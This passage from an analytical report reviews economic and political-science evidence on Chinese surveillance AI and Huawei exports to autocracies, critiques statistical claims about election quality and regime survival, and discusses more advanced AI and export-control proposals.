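Over the whole period, the largest decline is in peaceful elections, and there is no clear decline in fair elections. In September 2023, Beraja and colleagues gave the example of governments becoming less likely to allow opposition parties to run. Whether opposition parties can run is part of the fair elections measure, and the 2025 version omits the example.

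The decline in peaceful elections is partly a matter of definition, because that part of the index records whether riots and protests followed an election, whether the government used violence against demonstrators and whether civilians died, which are also forms of unrest. Only countries with years of high unrest can have purchases in those years, so their elections are likely to be less peaceful whether or not they buy cameras. Adjusting for total unrest should reduce this problem, and the estimate remains large after the adjustment. But with the same adjustment, mature democracies also show a decline, of between 0.315 and 0.482, so the link does not seem confined to autocracies and weak democracies.

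The year-by-year test is stronger because it compares each country with itself and measures elections after the purchase. Its estimates show how the link between imports and later election quality changes when unrest is one standard deviation higher. At average levels of unrest, imports had no clear link with later election quality (0.028, standard error 0.019), but at higher levels the link became negative. The overall estimate is slightly larger for smart city deals (-0.121, standard error 0.032) than for all deals together. Elections got worse overall in both tests, but this one shows a decline in fairness that the other does not, and almost no decline in monitoring.

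Neither test shows that the technology caused the decline. Beraja and colleagues write that imports and weaker institutions may be "joint outcomes of regimes' move towards greater political control". A government determined to keep power may buy cameras and also manipulate elections, and the elections might have become just as bad without the cameras. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also noted that the data cannot show whether surveillance speeds up the erosion of democracy or whether that erosion makes leaders want surveillance.

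Beraja and colleagues repeated the "joint outcome" interpretation in their 2024 commentary, but a New Zealand website that reprinted it claimed in an added summary line that they had concluded that China's exports "are eroding democratic institutions".

### Did heavy importers become democracies less often?

Finally, Beraja and colleagues looked at entrenchment more directly by comparing how many autocracies and weak democracies became consolidated democracies. They split these countries at the median of their imports of Chinese AI during high unrest, and tracked regime changes with data from V-Dem, a research project that measures democracy. Only 1 of the 21 heavy importers became a consolidated democracy (4.8%), compared with 5 of the 23 light importers (21.7%).

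The difference involves only six countries, though it looks large. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if imports made no difference. There are 7,059,052 ways to choose six countries from 44. Exactly one of the six is a heavy importer in 706,629 of them (10.0%), and none is in 1.4%.

A two-sided test also counts results at least as unlikely in the other direction. There is a 6.6% chance that five of the six are heavy importers and a 0.8% chance that all six are. Adding the four figures gives a p-value of about 0.19. A split at least this uneven would arise by chance nearly one time in five, well above the usual threshold of one in twenty. With only six transitions, the test could have met that threshold only if all six countries had been in the same group.

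The comparison also does not adjust for initial differences between the two groups. A weak democracy with a Polity score of 6 is already much closer to consolidated democracy than a one-party state is, so the light importers may have had less far to go. Beraja and colleagues count only purchases made during high unrest, so a country that bought many Chinese systems in calm years would count as a light importer. They acknowledge that the sample is small and write only that these tactics "may indeed entrench non-democratic regimes".

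## Does imported surveillance keep autocrats in power, and what follows for more advanced AI?

The wider argument that AI entrenches authoritarian rule depends on several claims. Autocrats must be able to obtain the technology, and it must help them control people, including outside China, where police may have less money and training. The extra control must also keep them in power longer. Extending the argument to more advanced AI assumes that more capable systems will have stronger effects. The trade data are good evidence that autocrats can obtain surveillance AI, but the other claims need evidence from elsewhere.

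### Police purchases and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), by the same four economists, provides the most direct evidence that facial recognition helps an autocracy. It compares unrest in Chinese prefectures with local police purchases of facial recognition, using data on 9,267 unrest events from 2014 to 2020 and 28,023 contracts between security agencies and facial recognition firms. It counts only protests, demands and threats as unrest, so a wave of arrests could not raise the figures, though it might in the trade study.

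To test whether unrest leads to purchases, they estimated this equation:

AIᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = βUnrestᵢₜ + αₜ + γᵢ + δₜXᵢ + εᵢₜ

Unrest in prefecture i and quarter t predicts police purchases in the next quarter. As in the trade study, αₜ and γᵢ are time and place effects, and X covers local characteristics such as GDP and government revenue. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, purchases in the next quarter were about 0.20 standard deviations higher (standard error 0.04). Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest. Quarterly data make the order of events much clearer than the annual data in the trade study.

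Something else could still have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the economists also looked at unrest predicted by the weather. An algorithm searched 18 weather variables for combinations that predicted unrest, especially on days when another prefecture already had unrest. Purchases also rose after this predicted unrest, with an estimate of 0.377 (0.084). That estimate depends partly on how the procedure randomly divides the data. Across 100 random divisions, the median was 0.241, much closer to the simple result.

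It is harder to test whether the technology then reduces unrest, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore asked whether weather that usually brings unrest has less effect where the police already own more AI:

Unrestᵢₜ = β₁AIstockᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + β₂Weatherᵢₜ + β₃(Weatherᵢₜ × AIstockᵢ,ₜ₋₁) + αₜ + γᵢ + δₜXᵢ + εᵢₜ

The estimates are 0.918 for β₂ (standard error 0.161) and -0.227 for β₃ (standard error 0.115). A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI therefore reduces the effect of the weather by about a quarter, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about a half.

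AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect (-0.044, standard error 0.030). This makes it less likely that the result just reflects well-run local governments that adopt new technology. Adjusting for police hiring also made little difference. But only the weather is random in this design. Police forces chose how much AI to buy, and those that bought more may also have changed their methods in other ways.

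Facial recognition worked better when combined with high-resolution cameras, and cameras alone had no clear effect. Based on the published coefficients, one standard deviation more of the combination reduced the weather's effect on unrest by about 60%. In average weather, however, prefectures with more of the combination had more unrest (0.246, standard error 0.107), possibly because police install the equipment in troubled places. The evidence for suppression therefore comes from periods when the weather made unrest unusually likely.

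The purchases also helped the industry. Firms that won a police contract after local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 48.6%, and became about three times as likely to start exporting. *AI-tocracy* describes a cycle in which spending on repression funds innovation, which then strengthens the regime. But the economists say they do not think China's political stability comes mainly from AI.

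### Huawei's projects abroad

Chinese police can match faces against a database of every adult citizen, but many foreign buyers have no such database. The best evidence about other countries concerns telecommunications equipment. In *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025), the political scientists Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter studied 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, worth about $1.6 billion in total. Communications projects made up about 90% of that value.

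Carter and Carter estimated the effect of each Huawei project by comparing the recipient's actual level of digital repression with the level projected without the project. To make these projections, they modeled how digital repression changes over time, using data from countries without Huawei projects and from recipients before their projects began. They then fitted the model to at least five years of each recipient's history before its project and projected it forward.

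The measures of repression are expert ratings from V-Dem. The table gives the estimates for projects worth at least $1 million, with standard errors in brackets:

| Type of repression | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Internet filtering | 0.399 (0.093) | 0.077 (0.052) |
| Internet shutdowns | 0.433 (0.102) | -0.125 (0.135) |
| Social media monitoring | 0.395 (0.165) | 0.203 (0.135) |
| Arrests for online political content | 0.207 (0.077) | -0.180 (0.176) |

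All four kinds of repression rose in autocracies. Carter and Carter put the increases in filtering, shutdowns and monitoring at 20–25% of the average gap between autocracies and democracies, and the increase in arrests at about 10%. Their figure for filtering is slightly high, because the gap is 2.22 points and the estimates for projects of different sizes are 13–22% of it.

The abstract's claim of no effect in democracies is too strong. For projects worth at least $250,000, filtering in democracies rose by 0.140 (0.059). Monitoring, the outcome closest to surveillance AI, also rose about half as much in democracies as in autocracies, and the difference between the two estimates is well within the margin of error. Shutdowns and filtering differ much more clearly between regimes.

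Other Chinese aid, loans and weapons had no similar effect on the expert ratings, which suggests that experts weren't simply assuming the worst wherever they saw a large Chinese presence. Ratings from Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, gave similar results. General growth in internet and telephone access did not predict more repression either. These are good reasons to think that Huawei's projects contributed to repression in autocracies. The data don't show which equipment mattered, or whether facial recognition played any part.

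The two studies also divide countries differently. Carter and Carter's results hold when they draw the line between autocracy and democracy at a Polity score of 0, but the trade study puts every country below 7 in its low-scoring group. With the line at 0, a weak democracy scoring 4 would be among Carter and Carter's democracies, which showed no consistent rise in repression. However, democracies with weaker courts, media and civil society used Huawei's technology more for shutdowns and monitoring.

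Costa Rica, the fourth-largest recipient, shows how such checks can work. Its president quietly created a unit that collected confidential personal data from other parts of the government. In 2020 prosecutors raided presidential offices, officials resigned and the president closed the unit.

Larger and poorer countries received more Huawei projects, as did countries that already had Chinese aid. Regime type did not predict which countries received them. Carter and Carter contrast this with Chinese facial recognition, which they say goes disproportionately to non-democracies with a history of unrest. They cite the trade study for that claim.

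Different methods may explain part of the contrast. In a simple comparison, autocracies also seemed to receive more from Huawei, but the difference disappeared after adjustments that included income per person, which the trade study leaves out. Huawei's equipment costs up to 30% less than its competitors', so price may also explain part of the autocratic bias that the trade study finds.

### Uganda and the difficulty of using the equipment

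In 2015 the Chinese ambassador gave President Yoweri Museveni of Uganda a "safe city" system with 20 cameras at ten points in Kampala. Huawei had nearly finished it by September 2016. By 2018 the police were tracking Bobi Wine, a musician who had become Museveni's leading opponent. They put spyware on his phone and asked Huawei engineers, who shared an office with them, to help operate it. According to the press investigations that Carter and Carter cite, the engineers helped the police intercept Wine's encrypted messages and follow his location. In 2019 the security forces also agreed to buy Huawei's facial recognition system.

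This is strong evidence that imported expertise can help a government spy on an opponent, though the help involved his phone rather than facial recognition. It is weak evidence that the technology kept Museveni in power, because he had already ruled for almost thirty years when the cameras arrived.

The police also needed outside help. Feldstein's 2021 book on digital repression, which Carter and Carter cite, describes several governments that bought such tools and struggled to use them. Shutting down the internet is technically easier than following individuals, so a government with few trained staff may get more use from a shutdown than from a network of cameras. A supplier can provide engineers, as Huawei did in Uganda and Zambia, but the government then depends on a foreign company for part of its security work.

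### Recent exports and other suppliers

Newer evidence comes from internal documents leaked in 2025 from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells a commercial version of the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system. In *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, Benson and Goldstein (2026) found that the company had exported its systems to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. Geedge's researchers were also exploring whether large language models could combine people's movements, contacts and browsing to predict who might cause trouble.

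Benson and Goldstein accept that it is unclear what these systems can really do, and they give no evidence that foreign customers have received the predictive tools. The leak confirms that Chinese companies still sell surveillance and censorship systems to repressive governments, but it doesn't show how well the newest methods work.

China also cooperates directly with foreign police. A later paper co-written by Sheena Greitens, who worked on the Strauss Center's *China's Authoritarian Exports* (2025), counts at least 205 Chinese police and security agreements with more than 74 countries since 2006. This cooperation could help buyers operate their surveillance equipment, but the count is little guide to what each agreement provides.

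Other countries supply many of the same governments. In Beraja and colleagues' trade data, China accounted for about 26% of the surveillance AI deals of autocracies and weak democracies, and about 22% of their smart city deals. About 65% of all their deals were with neither China nor the United States. These figures include some sales to private businesses, but they suggest that most governments could find another supplier if China stopped selling. China would still matter more than its share suggests if its systems were cheaper or better suited to repression.

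Western and other non-Chinese companies also sell censorship tools. In 2021, for example, the research group Top10VPN investigated the Israeli firm Allot as part of an inquiry into the companies behind internet shutdowns.

### Does more control make a regime last longer?

*AI-tocracy* measures unrest and *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* measures repression, but neither tests whether regimes survive longer. The second paper leaves the effects on coups and regime collapse to future research. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* provides more direct evidence by comparing regime changes, but the comparison depends on only six transitions to democracy.

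Suppressing protest would plausibly help autocrats stay in power. In a discussion mainly of sub-Saharan Africa, Carter and Carter report that coups and assassinations caused 70% of autocrats' exits between 1960 and 1989, but 25% between 1990 and 2021. Elections, term limits and popular pressure caused 68% in the later period. If surveillance prevents opponents from organising, it reduces what is now the more common threat.

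But repression also has drawbacks. An internet shutdown can stop a protest from spreading, but it deprives the security services of information about who is involved. Carter and Carter suggest that digital repression may also discourage foreign investment and slow economic growth. A government could therefore become more repressive without becoming more secure. Cameras in public places also give a ruler limited protection against the officers who control them.

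### From facial recognition to more capable AI

That last problem underlies the strongest argument that more advanced AI will entrench autocrats. Autocrats rely on informers, analysts, police and soldiers to watch and coerce a country, and these people may refuse orders or join the opposition. If AI could do their work, a ruler would need the loyalty of fewer people, and a regime might survive even after most of its supporters had turned against it. The extreme case is lock-in, where neither protesters nor insiders could remove the government.

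Some evidence fits the start of this process. *AI-tocracy* finds that Chinese police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought facial recognition, and that desk officers made up a larger share of new recruits. Benson and Goldstein say AI does work that once needed "armies of human analysts". Both sources describe the work of watching people, where software can most easily replace staff.

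Writers disagree about how far surveillance decisions have been automated. Barez, Friend and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* that current systems already make decisions with "no human in the loop", and that this strengthens authoritarian power. *Data-Centric Authoritarianism* (2025), a report by the National Endowment for Democracy (NED), an American foundation, is more cautious. It puts China at the forefront of exporting such methods but finds that officials still make most public security decisions, while algorithms increasingly suggest or carry out some of them. The shift towards desk officers in China fits better with NED's account, since someone still has to interpret the results.

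The trade study provides little evidence about more advanced AI. Its data end in 2021 and cover only facial recognition, which mainly identifies people. A camera can find a protester, but an officer still has to make the arrest and could refuse. Systems that also replaced the officer would be a much larger change, and evidence about cameras is a poor guide to their effects. The age of the data could also lead readers to underestimate newer surveillance systems, which can analyse messages and social ties that facial recognition cannot.

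Buyers' motives also make it harder to extrapolate to more advanced AI. Some governments want cheap equipment or better traffic management, so a sale to an autocracy is not necessarily a step towards tighter control. "Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI" treats imports and weaker elections as both resulting from a government's search for control. If that is right, more capable AI would be most dangerous in the hands of governments already determined to use it for repression, and the number of countries that buy it would be a poor measure of the danger.

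### Proposals and current rules

In their 2024 commentary, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman drew on these findings to call for tighter regulation of the AI trade. They compared AI trained on data from political repression to goods made with child labour, and the loss of civil liberties in importing countries to pollution. They described facial recognition as a dual-use technology, with both harmful and legitimate uses, and wanted rules that would preserve its benefits for consumers and firms.

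The child labour comparison is imperfect because a country can refuse to import goods made by children, but an autocrat who wants surveillance AI for repression has no reason to refuse it. Exporting countries would have to impose the restrictions, and many of them would have to agree, since most sales to autocracies and weak democracies come from outside China.

Benson and Goldstein, who do not cite the trade study, would instead restrict access to the advanced chips that Chinese companies need. Geedge's researchers complained of "GPU limitations" in 2024 and turned to methods that needed less computing power, so American controls may have slowed them. This evidence comes from one company, and Benson and Goldstein expect Chinese firms to get around the controls eventually. The United States has since relaxed its rules to let approved Chinese customers buy some advanced chips.

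China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026, but most AI could still be exported freely, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The commerce ministry's explanation, as reported by the state news agency Xinhua in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), names tools for writing malicious code and finding software flaws but does not mention facial recognition or video surveillance. The draft would also ban exports of core technology from large models trained on key sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). This might affect some systems trained on police data, but the draft's stated purpose is to protect China's security, not the people whom foreign governments watch.
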